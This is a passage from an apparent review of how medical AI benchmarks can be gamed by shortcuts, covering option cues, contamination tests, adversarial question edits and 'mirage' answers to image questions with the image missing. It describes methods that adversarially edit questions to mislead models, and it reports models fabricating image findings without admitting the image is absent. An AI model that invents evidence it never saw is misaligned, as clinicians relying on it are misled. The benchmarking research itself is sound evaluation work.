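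The model's written reasoning showed several strategies. In one example, it relied on the idea that highly specific answers are often correct in exams when the others are generic. In another, it chose the option that looked most like a typical exam answer. It also applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to an invented one, which sometimes worked, and made up details about the Glianorex, which usually led to a wrong answer. It showed no significant preference for longer or shorter options, so length was probably not an important cue in this exam.

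Models trained for medicine also did better. Two of them were made by giving the general-purpose model Mistral 7B medical training that included multiple-choice questions. Both beat the original on the English exam, but not on the French one. Medical training can't teach facts about an organ that doesn't exist, so the improvement must have come from exam technique or general patterns in medicine. Across general-purpose and medical models, those that scored higher on MedQA also tended to score higher on the English Glianorex exam. Griot and colleagues suggest that some progress on medical exams may therefore reflect better pattern recognition. But stronger models tend to be better at most tasks, so the correlation is weak evidence for this.

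### Cues from machine-written questions

The main objection to the Glianorex exam is that language models wrote the questions. A model that bases the correct answer on a textbook passage but invents the three wrong ones may word the wrong ones differently, and other language models may be good at noticing the difference. A high score would then reflect a flaw in this exam rather than a general weakness of exams written by people.

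As precautions, Griot and colleagues used two different models as writers, shuffled the options and had doctors check samples of the material. They also argue that leftover bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap between models and doctors, because the doctors scored so low. This argument is weak because people would miss cues hidden in the fine detail of machine-written text, so the two doctors' low scores don't rule them out. Using two writers is only a partial safeguard, since both are language models and worked from the same prompts.

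*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* describes mixed evidence on machine-written exam questions. Some studies raise concerns that these questions are easier than those written by teachers, while others find little difference after careful prompting and expert review. The studies are mostly about human candidates, so they can't show whether the questions contain cues that only models can use.

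On FreeMedQA, GPT-4o scored 37.34% from the options alone, about 9 points less than DeepSeek-V3 scored from the Glianorex options, even though FreeMedQA's questions are about real medicine and could have been in GPT-4o's training data. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if the Glianorex options contained more cues. The average of 64% is therefore good evidence that models can do well on an exam without knowing its subject, but it probably overstates how well they could do this way on a licensing exam.

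### Separating contamination from other shortcuts

An options-only score doesn't show whether a model relied on memory or on cues in the options, so researchers have designed tests that isolate one or the other. In their 2024 options-only study, Balepur and colleagues also showed models the full question but put the correct answer beside all four letters. The options then gave no hint about which letter the original exam had used, so only a model that remembered the letter could do better than chance. The researchers also tried blank options and no options at all. Across all these tests, the models beat the baseline only once, and barely. This is good evidence that they hadn't memorised the letters, but a model could still have remembered the wording of an answer.

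Another approach is to test whether models remember the stem. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each of their models the first half of 180 questions and asked for the rest. One prompt named the question set and asked for the exact original wording, while the other described the text only as a medical exam question. If a model had memorised the set, naming it should have helped. The similarity between the models' text and the original averaged 22.4 out of 100 with the name and 22.3 without it. The models produced close copies in 10 out of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 without. The models that were best at rebuilding questions from their options gained no more from the name than the others did, which is further evidence that rebuilding depends mainly on inference.

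This test can only detect whether a model has memorized a question's exact wording. A model trained on many discussions of the question might have learned the answer without being able to reproduce that wording.

In principle, newly written questions avoid that problem. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* compared published questions with new ones written by experts and found that the models' accuracy on the two sets differed by no more than 5 points. The researchers warn that this doesn't rule out contamination, because the new questions tested the same standard knowledge in different words. Similar scores don't rule out option cues either, since new questions can also contain them.

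Showing models only the options from new, human-written questions that have never been online would separate the explanations better. The models couldn't have memorized these questions, so any score above chance would have to come from cues in the options or from guessing what the question was. If the same models scored higher on the options from older public questions of similar quality, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much memory adds to the score.

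## Editing the text of the question

Models can earn some points from the options alone, but most of a high score depends on the stem. Researchers edit the stem to find out which parts of it a model uses.

Some edits reword a question without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "ibuprofen" with the brand name "Advil". Others add irrelevant details. If a man with pain on urination mentions that his neighbour's cat has lupus, chlamydia is still the most likely cause. Neither kind of edit should change the answer. A third kind changes a fact on which the answer depends. Penicillin is a standard treatment for a streptococcal sore throat, but a patient who has had a severe allergic reaction to it needs a different antibiotic. A model that simply repeated memorised answers would look reliable on the first two kinds of edit but would still choose penicillin for the allergic patient.

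### Brand names for generic names

*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in 378 MedQA and 348 MedMCQA questions. Two physicians on the team reviewed the edited questions and removed any that the swap had made inaccurate or ambiguous. Accuracy fell by 1% to 10%, and by about 4% on average. For Llama 3 70B, one of the stronger open models of the time, it fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. Commercial models scored higher, and their accuracy fell less.

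The larger models were right more than 97% of the time when asked directly to match brand and generic names. Gallifant and colleagues therefore suspect contamination, because a model that had memorised a question with the generic name might not recognise it with the brand name.

Contamination does not explain the paper's own results well. The researchers searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for runs of eight tokens (a few words) from the questions. They found matches for 99% of MedQA's test questions and 34% of MedMCQA's, yet the models' scores fell more on MedMCQA. If contamination caused the drops, they should have been larger on MedQA. Some matches may also be stock exam phrases, because the runs were so short.

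Another possibility is that generic names contain useful hints. Many have an ending that indicates the type of drug, such as -pril or -olol, and brand names usually don't. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes tests of Olmo 3, a more recent open model. For 12% to 18% of the drugs tested, the model seemed to rely on such word parts, and for another 51% to 59% it showed little knowledge of the specific drug. Doctors use these endings too, so relying on them is a shortcut only when a question requires more than the drug's class.

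Gallifant and colleagues didn't give the edited questions to doctors. Exam questions overwhelmingly use generic drug names, so human candidates might also lose a few points on unfamiliar brand names.

### Irrelevant sentences

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o take medical terms from the wrong options and write irrelevant sentences using them. Some sentences used the term as a joke or metaphor, and others applied it to a relative, friend or pet.

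One question is about a six-year-old boy with painful urination and red urine, and the options describe types of virus. In the edited version, the patient jokes that a mystery novel has a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this "a direct clue" and chose a single-stranded DNA virus, even though it noted that the virus it identified doesn't typically cause urinary infections.

Accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence. Commercial models lost just under 4% on average and general-purpose open models about 11%. The reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the least affected. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

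GPT-4o's reference to a clue suggests one reason for the errors. Exam writers seldom include a pointless sentence, so a test-taker, human or AI, might assume that a strange one is a hint. That would be a bad habit with real patients. Vishwanath and colleagues contrast the models with clinicians, who routinely filter out irrelevant details, but they report no clinicians' scores and no medical review of the edited questions.

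In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made the sentences more tempting. An AI model wrote eight candidate sentences of each type for every wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that moved that same model most strongly toward a wrong answer. The accuracy of nine open models then fell by 19 to 32 percentage points. MedGemma 27B fell from 73.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3 8B fell from 63.4% to 33.7% when it answered immediately, and from 77.5% to 57.0% when it reasoned first. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of the edited questions and found none whose correct answer had changed. Their check doesn't show how often the edits would mislead a doctor.

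Hong and colleagues also blocked four models from using the added sentence while processing the rest of the question. The models' average accuracy was 40.8% with the misleading sentence and 64.4% when it was blocked, about the same as on the original questions. When the added sentence instead pointed to the correct option, accuracy rose to 78.5%, then fell back to 65.0% when the sentence was blocked.

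This is good evidence of a shortcut, because accuracy rose when the added sentence pointed to the correct answer. Merely making the questions longer or harder wouldn't have had that effect. But all nine models were fairly small, and the earlier results suggest that stronger ones would lose less accuracy.

### Misleading details about the patient

In *MedFuzz*, Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024) tried to mislead models with details about a patient's background. They told GPT-4 the correct answer and asked it to add details that would leave that answer unchanged but tempt a test-taker who relied on stereotypes. If the tested model still answered correctly, GPT-4 used that model's reasoning and its confidence in each option to try again, up to five times.

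In one question, a six-year-old boy has anaemia and severe bone pain, and his blood contains elongated, curved cells, which point to sickle cell disease. GPT-4 edited the question to add that the family was poor and used herbal remedies, that the parents came from a region where haemoglobin C, another inherited blood variant, is more common, and that a sibling had alpha-thalassaemia. The tested model then changed its answer from sickle cell disease to haemoglobin C.

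Poverty and herbal remedies are weak grounds for changing the diagnosis, but ancestry and family history are real evidence about inherited disorders. The question also refers to a picture of the boy's haemoglobin test, which doctors would normally use to tell these disorders apart, but the model did not receive the picture. A careful doctor given the same text might also have become less certain.

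Ness and colleagues had physicians review only ten of the successful edits, which GPT-4 had ranked as the best examples. To check whether the edits had worked by chance, they compared selected cases with 30 harmless edits of similar length and structure. Only the sickle cell case produced a significantly larger effect than the harmless edits.

Even after five attempts at editing the questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to 76.6%, which the researchers give as the human average on the US licensing exam. That average comes from ordinary questions, so it doesn't show how people would have scored on the edited ones.

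### A detail that changes the answer

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced mARC, a set of 100 questions. They resemble familiar cases but include a detail that makes the usual answer wrong.

In one question, a patient on blood thinners becomes less alert. A doctor would normally order a head scan to look for bleeding. But this patient has anencephaly, which the question's writers treat as having no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. The correct answer is to gather more clinical information. Babies with anencephaly rarely survive more than a few days, so the question tests logic more than a situation a doctor is likely to face.

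Models that didn't reason at length did poorly on mARC, but newer reasoning models have caught up with doctors. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), five physicians averaged 66% on the test and Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75%. The physicians' scores were not statistically significantly different from those of Claude, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 Fast.

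On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians answered incorrectly. Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 11 of these, and Shidara and colleagues suggest that strong models may be less prone than people to fall back on familiar responses. But this comparison uses only questions that most physicians got wrong, which biases it towards Claude, just as using only questions that Claude got wrong would bias it towards the physicians.

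mARC has two advantages over the other tests in this section: specialists validated the questions, and doctors took the same test as the models. The doctors' score of 66% also shows that people can fall for these traps. However, the questions don't come in matched pairs. A model that orders the scan may have missed the importance of anencephaly, but nobody knows whether it would have answered an ordinary version correctly. About half the questions also offer an option to seek more data, which could help a model that tends to choose caution.

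### An automated search for failures

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) built a system that keeps editing a question until the model gets it wrong or has answered correctly for five rounds. Their study, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, appeared in *Nature Health* in July 2026.

The researchers first gave 16 models unedited MedQA questions, and the median score was 86%. When they then told the models that more than one option could be correct, instead of only one, the median fell to 80%. They kept this instruction for the rest of the test. For each model, they selected 100 questions it had answered correctly.

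A controlling program based on OpenAI's o3 then chose from six types of edit. Where two physicians reviewed a sample of 100 edited MedQA questions, the last column below gives the share they judged valid.

| Edit | What changes | Correct answer afterwards | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question inversion | "Which is" becomes "which is not" | All the other options | 96% |
| Impossible value | A number becomes physically impossible, and a new option points out the error | The new option | 97% |
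| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces the correct option | The replacement | Assumed valid |
| Extra options | The list grows to eight or nine options | Unchanged | 86% |
| Irrelevant sentence | A remark about a relative or pet, for example | Unchanged | Assumed valid |
| Misleading framing | Three sentences favour a wrong answer, for example by saying that colleagues prefer it | Unchanged | Not reported |

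In each round, the program picked an edit and the model answered the new version. If the answer was wrong, the system recorded a failure and stopped. If it was right, the program reviewed the earlier attempts, chose another edit or a combination of edits, and applied it to the original question. The first three rounds used one or two edits each, and the last two rounds could combine more.

The median failure rate was 94%. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest, at 69%. Three repeat runs with o3 averaged 77.3% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so chance variation between runs was small. None of the models was newer than June 2025.

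### What the 94% measures

The 94% includes every case in which a model failed at least once in up to five chances, so it is not the error rate on a typical edited question. On ordinary questions, the same models had a median score of 86%.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing each edited version, independently of the others. Its chance of failing at least once in five rounds is 1 - 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%, which is close to o4-mini's result. A 43% chance per round would give 94%. The real rounds were not independent, because the program adapted to earlier answers and the combinations became harder, but repeated attempts can still turn a moderate failure rate per round into a very high overall rate.

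Repeated editing doesn't explain all the failures, because Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 often failed on the first edit, and inverting the question alone caused an average failure rate of 60%. Pan and colleagues also made single edits to 192 open-ended health questions. Each edit targeted something the model had done correctly in its first answer, such as advising the patient to seek emergency care. The six best models still failed more than 70% of the time.

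Both tests began with items a model had answered correctly, so its results could only get worse. Some of those first answers may have been lucky. A useful control would give the model five harmless rewordings of each question and count the question as failed if the model got any of them wrong. The difference between that failure rate and the 94% would better measure the effect of the edits.

The search shows that most questions have some edited version that a model will get wrong, which is useful for finding weaknesses. To estimate how often a model would fail in practice, researchers would need to use each edit about as often as similar problems occur in real cases. Pan and colleagues rate question inversion, the most effective edit on MedQA, as having low clinical plausibility. Several of the researchers belong to the Munich Center for Machine Learning, whose *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026)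 goes too far in presenting the results as evidence that high exam scores "are an illusion".

### Failures that may not be medical errors

Inverted questions are also strictly graded. With five options, a model must select all four that were originally wrong and leave out the one that was right. A test-taker who judged each option correctly 95% of the time would answer only about 77% of these questions correctly.

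Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered a question about why a man had caught gonorrhoea again in each of the first four rounds. The original answer was antigenic variation, in which the bacterium changes its surface to escape the immune system. In the fifth round, the program added a remark about a puppy's vaccinations and asked which options were *not* the best explanation. Claude correctly left out antigenic variation and selected three of the other four options, but it missed "lack of necessary vaccination". The remark about the puppy may have distracted it, but Pan and colleagues interpret trouble with inverted questions as a sign of surface-level pattern matching, and this answer is consistent with Claude having learned the original answer.

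Other recorded failures are medically debatable. One question asks why birth control pills failed in a woman taking the antibiotic rifampicin. The original answer is that rifampicin increases the activity of a liver enzyme that breaks down the hormones. The system added an option in which rifampicin speeds up a different process for clearing one of the hormones. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose both answers, which was recorded as a failure, although rifampicin can increase that process too and the instructions allowed more than one answer.

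The physicians' review suggests that about 14% of the questions with extra options were faulty. The share could be higher among the recorded failures, because even a model that reasons well is likely to "fail" a faulty question, and the search stops when it finds a failure. Pan and colleagues don't separately report how many of the edits that ended a search were valid. They also don't report how doctors scored on the edited questions, so it is unclear how many of the questions that models failed doctors would also get wrong.

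## Withholding or swapping the image

Many exam questions put part of the evidence in an image, which an experimenter can remove without changing the text. If the image is necessary, removing it should reduce accuracy to about chance. Gu and colleagues, the Microsoft team that also reordered and replaced the options in NEJM questions, found that accuracy often falls much less than that.

### Journal cases without their pictures

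The team put 743 NEJM cases and 1,141 JAMA cases to six models, once with the image and once with the text alone.

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
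| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

The small drops in accuracy on JAMA when images are removed are mostly not evidence of shortcuts, because clinicians who rated the question sets for the study judged that the text alone is enough to answer most JAMA cases. This also makes GPT-5's 86.6% score on JAMA weak evidence that it can interpret medical images.

Only some questions in the NEJM set require the image. On the 175 that clinicians judged impossible to answer without it, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 37.7% when the image was withheld. If all 175 are among the larger set of 743, they make up less than a quarter of that set but account for about half of the correct answers GPT-5 lost.

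Corrected for guessing, those two scores become 0.58 and 0.22, so GPT-5 kept about 38% of its above-chance score on questions it should not have been able to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini kept between 35% and 42%. Most of the score that the models kept came from links between the questions and their original options, since the same models fell to chance when Gu and colleagues replaced the distractors.

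GPT-4o's score of 3.4% on the 175 questions without the image reflects its refusals to answer, the most sensible behaviour of any model in the group. It didn't refuse every question with a missing image, since its score on the JAMA cases fell by just 1 point. A text-only score therefore depends on how often a model guesses as well as how accurately, and a large drop can be a good sign because the model may have declined to guess.

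The prompt asks only for an option. It also refers to "the provided image", which probably further discouraged the other models from declining to answer. Gu and colleagues list no separate prompt for the text-only test, so the models apparently received this one without an image.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) studied this situation directly in *Mirage*. They use "mirage" for an answer that describes an image nobody supplied, with no sign of doubt or mention that the image is missing. In mirage mode, the experimenter asks an image question without the image and doesn't tell the model it is missing.

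To measure how often mirages occur, the researchers wrote 200 questions about non-existent pictures, ten in each of 20 categories. One was about the type of fracture visible in "this chest X-ray". They sent the questions to the models through the developers' APIs, and GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

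Small changes in the instructions had large effects. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in such tests, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. The same models noticed missing images more often in their consumer apps, but writing "Number of attachments: 1" above the question largely undid this. That line is a false statement by the user, which makes the models' error more understandable, but hospital software could easily produce the same line after a failed upload.

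Other researchers have found similar rates. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tested 14 models on ten kinds of image question and reported mirage rates from 57.3% to 75.0%. Its tests included unrelated images as well as missing ones.

A model can also state that the image is missing and answer anyway. *Hearsay* (2026) asked three leading models for a diagnosis in a fixed format, with separate fields for reasoning and diagnosis. Sometimes the reasoning acknowledged the missing image but the diagnosis field still named a disease, which the study calls a "hedged mirage". In the test condition where patients' demographic details influenced the diagnoses most, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses were hedged mirages. Multiple-choice tests record only the chosen option, so they can't show whether a model answered as if it had seen an image or guessed after recognizing that there was none.

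### The image-free accuracy ratio

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models in mirage mode on six public question sets, three of them medical or biological. They calculated a mirage score by dividing each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without the images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 75%. Mirage scores averaged between 70% and 80% for each model and between 60% and 99% for each question set.

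The ratio doesn't account for guessing. One of the sets was a version of VQA-RAD with 430 yes/no questions. Suppose a model gets 70% of such questions right with the images and 50% without them, by guessing at random. Its ratio is 50/70, or 71%, even though its accuracy has fallen to chance. A model that guessed at random both times would have a ratio of 100%, which would look like complete reliance on the text even though the model used neither the text nor the images.

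The problem is smaller with five options, but it remains. For three of the models, the researchers report how many of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions each answered correctly without images. The last column of this table gives the share of its above-chance score that each model kept without images.

| Model | With images | Without images | Ratio | Ratio after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
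| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

These counts don't fit one of the study's main claims. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and question set, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. But for Gemini 3 Pro, images added 39.9 points to a score of 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM, and 36.7 points to 32.1% on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. The claim is slightly too strong unless the counts come from separate runs, which they may, since the team published them for a filtering procedure.

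Gemini 3 Pro performed best of the three with images and worst without them. It may have declined to answer more often, as GPT-4o did, or guessed less accurately. Either would make the ratio low.

MedXpertQA-MM questions also include written case descriptions, which often contain real evidence. A score of 44% without the image is therefore less suspicious than it would be on questions like "What is the diagnosis?", whose stems give no information about the patient.

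If one answer is more common in a yes/no set, a model can also score well by favouring that answer, without using the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested a version of MedGemma 27B that accepts only text. They used 452 questions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, and the correct answer was always "Yes". The model scored 91.8%, 4.5 percentage points more than Gemma 4 26B scored with the X-rays. Answering "Yes" every time would have scored 100%.

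Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy on cases where the finding is present and the accuracy on cases where it is absent. A model that always answers "Yes" therefore gets (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%. On a larger set that included X-rays without the finding, the text-only model's balanced accuracy was 49.4%, so it did no better than chance at identifying which patients had the disease.

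### Mirage mode and guess mode

To test whether a question needs its image, researchers have often told a model that the image is missing and asked it to guess, which is called guess mode. To compare this with mirage mode, Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt, telling GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asking it to take its best guess and "write your reason for the chosen answer".

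GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in mirage mode in 23 subjects, higher in guess mode in 5, and the same in 2. If the two modes were equally good, a split that uneven among the 28 subjects without ties would occur less than 1% of the time.

The researchers think that in guess mode, when the model is told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the text. When it answers as though there were an image, they think it also draws on hidden patterns in the question set. If they are right, using guess mode to filter out questions that models can answer without the image will miss many of them.

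The lower score in guess mode may have simpler explanations. The guess-mode instruction required a written reason as well as revealing that the image was missing. Having to justify a guess could push a model towards options that are easy to defend from the text. The instruction also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer "based on the provided medical image". And a model told the image is missing may decline to answer more often, which would lower its score even if its guesses were just as good. Requiring a written reason in both modes would test the first explanation, and counting refusals in each mode would test the last.

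In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) present some evidence about what happens inside the models. They suspect that mirages have two causes. A model may answer directly from patterns in the text, or it may build an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answer from that.

To look for traces of mirages, they asked two open models the same questions with and without the image. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer both times in similar words. If the model said it couldn't answer without the image, they labelled its answer with the image as non-mirage. They then trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the models' internal activity while the image was present. The best type of classifier, which worked on matched pairs of answers, was right 96% to 97% of the time on VQA-RAD but only 71% to 76% on MedXpertQA.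 The text of VQA-RAD questions contains few clues to the answer, so this difference fits the idea that models imagine pictures when the text doesn't help them.

But the labels are only a rough guide. A model might see a fracture in the X-ray and also guess "fracture" when the X-ray is withheld, so its answer would count as mirage-like even though the model had used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis and leave testing it to future work. They didn't compare mirage mode with guess mode, so their results make the Stanford team's explanation more plausible but don't test it.

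### Why training lets models ignore the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. During training, a model receives a question and an image, assigns a probability to each possible answer, and incurs a penalty (the loss) that grows as the probability of the correct answer shrinks. The best possible model that ignores images has an average loss of H(A|Q), the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q. The best model that uses the image V as well has a loss of H(A|Q,V). The difference between them is the information that the image adds:

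I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) - H(A|Q,V)

When the image fully determines the answer to a yes/no question, learning to read it can eliminate a model's loss. If "Yes" and "No" are equally common, a model that ignores the image has a loss of 1 bit. If "Yes" is correct 90% of the time, that loss is only 0.47 bits. The more predictable the answers are from the text, the less a model can reduce its training loss by learning to read the image.

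Training data also pair every question with its proper image, so a model gets no examples of missing or mismatched images that would teach it to decline. The researchers suggest that it instead answers as if it had been given the image most likely to accompany the question.

To test this, they trained ten open models on questions that appeared with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The models had to answer only when the image was right. The rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models also became more likely to decline valid questions. One model, trained four times, declined between 3.5% and 25% of them, depending on the run.

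The experiment supports the missing training examples explanation better than the loss explanation. The researchers also added a term to the loss that, according to their theory, should put a model that ignores the image at a disadvantage. On its own, this term left the rate of mirages almost unchanged.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is tiny by current standards. They used 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. They removed the X-rays, so the training data contained only each question, its options and the correct answer.

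They then tested the model on questions that ReXVQA's creators had kept private. It scored higher than every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists, who had the X-rays, by more than 10% on average. Its explanations resembled those of models with access to the images. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have learned the test questions beforehand.

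The result depends on the model having trained on questions from the same collection. The private questions were new to it, but they had the same kinds of wording and distractors as the 100,000 it had trained on. If an option such as "no pleural effusion" is usually correct when it appears, a model can learn this from the training questions and apply it to the private ones. The radiologists had no such practice. A student who had worked through 100,000 past questions with an answer sheet and no X-rays might also outscore them without being able to read a scan.

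The experiment shows that a model trained on enough ReXVQA questions can answer many of them from the text alone. A multimodal model could therefore score above chance (25%), and even match the radiologists, without reading any X-rays. The text-only model's score is a better baseline for this set than chance.

This result doesn't show whether the leading models got their own ReXVQA scores the same way. They may have seen some of the public training questions, but not all of them had been fine-tuned on 100,000 of those questions, and they scored lower than the small model. Testing the small model on chest X-ray questions from another source would show how much of its skill was specific to ReXVQA. Training a similar model with the X-rays included would show how much the images add once a model has learned the patterns in the questions.

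*LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) tested several small models on four-option questions with the images removed. It excluded its own models, which had been trained on such questions, because this training can strengthen a preference for certain answer positions and make a score without images hard to interpret. Of the models tested, Qwen3-VL 4B fell from 53.9% to 36.5%, while two others fell to 21.9%, slightly below chance, apparently because they defaulted to one position.

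### Newer models and other question sets

Gu and colleagues and Asadi and colleagues mostly tested models from 2025. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which used 7,706 medical image questions and added the image and text separately, included a newer model, GPT-5.4. It scored 32.1% with the options alone, 52.3% with the options and image, 61.6% with the options and text, and 73.3% with all three.

The image added 20.2 points to GPT-5.4's score when the text was hidden but only 11.7 when it was visible. The text and image often point to the same answer, so an informative image may add little to the score once the model has the text. GPT-5.4 did use the images, but its score depended more on the text. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini gained only 6.4 points from the image when it also had the text. A separate model with 9 billion parameters, given only the text and options, scored 53.8%, higher than the 48.0% that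 MedGemma 27B scored with the images.

Models also differ in how much accuracy they keep without the images. *PathoJev* (2026) describes two models for pathology, the study of diseased tissue under the microscope. On the PathVQA question set, removing the images lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 94.6% to 62.1%, but the larger model's only from 95.1% to 86.2%. The smaller model's results alone would make the questions seem far more dependent on their images than the larger model's results suggest. The larger model may know more pathology, or it may have picked up more of PathVQA's patterns.

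Question writers can prevent much of this. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, models without the images scored close to chance. Neither MedGemma 4B nor GPT-5 could work out the disease from the text. MedGemma 4B almost always chose "no pathology seen", which was right for nearly all healthy patients and wrong for nearly all sick ones, while GPT-5 spread its guesses over all options.

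How an experimenter removes the image also affects the answers. Lotfinia and colleagues tested models with no image, with random noise and with a photograph of a cat. Gemma 4 26B declined every question about a finding when there was no image. It also declined most questions with the cat, usually with the explanation that "there is no chest". With the noise, it answered more than half the questions, always "No". Qwen3-VL 32B answered "Yes" to about 30% of the questions with no image and to none with the noise or the cat. Using only one of these tests can therefore mislead readers about how a model treats missing evidence.

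### Swapping in a different disease

In their most demanding test, Gu and colleagues kept the question and options but replaced the picture with one that matched a wrong option. In the dermatomyositis question, for example, one of the new pictures shows endocarditis, which becomes the correct answer.

They did this for 40 NEJM questions. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests the team used three new pictures for each question, as in its printed examples.

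| Model | Original image | Swapped image | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | -31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | -33.3 |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | -24.2 |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | -34.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | +5.0 |

The printed examples mark the disease in the new picture as correct, so the 51.7% in the second column is the share of cases in which GPT-5 changed to the right diagnosis. If the old diagnosis had counted as correct, 51.7% would be the share in which GPT-5 kept that diagnosis despite the new picture.

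Gu and colleagues conclude that the models relied on shortcuts, because a model that understood the pictures should have revised its answers. But the scores are also strong evidence that the models used the pictures. GPT-5 scored 51.7% with the new pictures. If it had ignored them and given the same answers as before, it would have scored at most 5.6%. The 83.3% of its answers that named the original disease would all have been wrong, and the other 16.7% were distractors, each of which could match at most one of the three new pictures.

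The types of error are more informative than the total, but Gu and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers repeated the original diagnosis and how many named a third disease. Naming a third disease would suggest that the model misread the image. Of the five models' 45 answers to the nine swaps printed in the paper, 18 were right, 12 repeated the original diagnosis and 15 named another disease. GPT-5 was right five times out of nine and repeated the original diagnosis twice. These nine cases may be unrepresentative, but they don't suggest that repeating the original diagnosis was the main problem.

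### Whether the new pictures were harder

NEJM chooses its pictures because they show a disease well. Gu and colleagues found the replacements with Google's image search, looking for similar pictures of the same body part, taken in the same way. They checked by hand that each one matched its label, but they don't mention showing the pictures to doctors who didn't know the answer. A picture can show a real case of porphyria without showing enough to rule out dermatomyositis.

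One swap shown in the paper seems to be an example of this. For a question about a malformation at the base of the brain, the team inserted a picture labelled as a cerebral aneurysm. All five models answered Paget disease, a bone disorder. A weakness shared by the models, which came from two companies, could explain the agreement, but an unclear picture would explain it just as well.

GPT-4o's results are evidence against this explanation. If the new pictures had been much harder, its score should have fallen too, but it rose slightly. However, GPT-4o got only 44 of 120 right with the original pictures, and refusals may have affected its score in both conditions.

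The models may also have done better with the original images because they learned some of them in training. The NEJM pictures have been online for years, often near their diagnoses. If the models did learn them, part of the fall in accuracy would come from memory of those images and not from a general weakness in using visual evidence.

To separate these explanations from a failure to follow the picture, an experimenter could also swap in a new picture of the original disease, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. If accuracy fell as much as it did with pictures of a different disease, the new pictures would be harder or less familiar. If accuracy did not fall, the models would be failing specifically when the picture contradicted the expected answer.

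Lotfinia and colleagues applied this control to chest X-rays, replacing each one with two from other patients in turn. One matched the original on whether the finding in question was present or absent, and the other did not. A perfect reader would keep every correct answer when the X-rays matched and change every one when they didn't.

| System | Answers kept, same status | Answers changed, opposite status |
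|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 86.4% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 100.0% | 0.0% |

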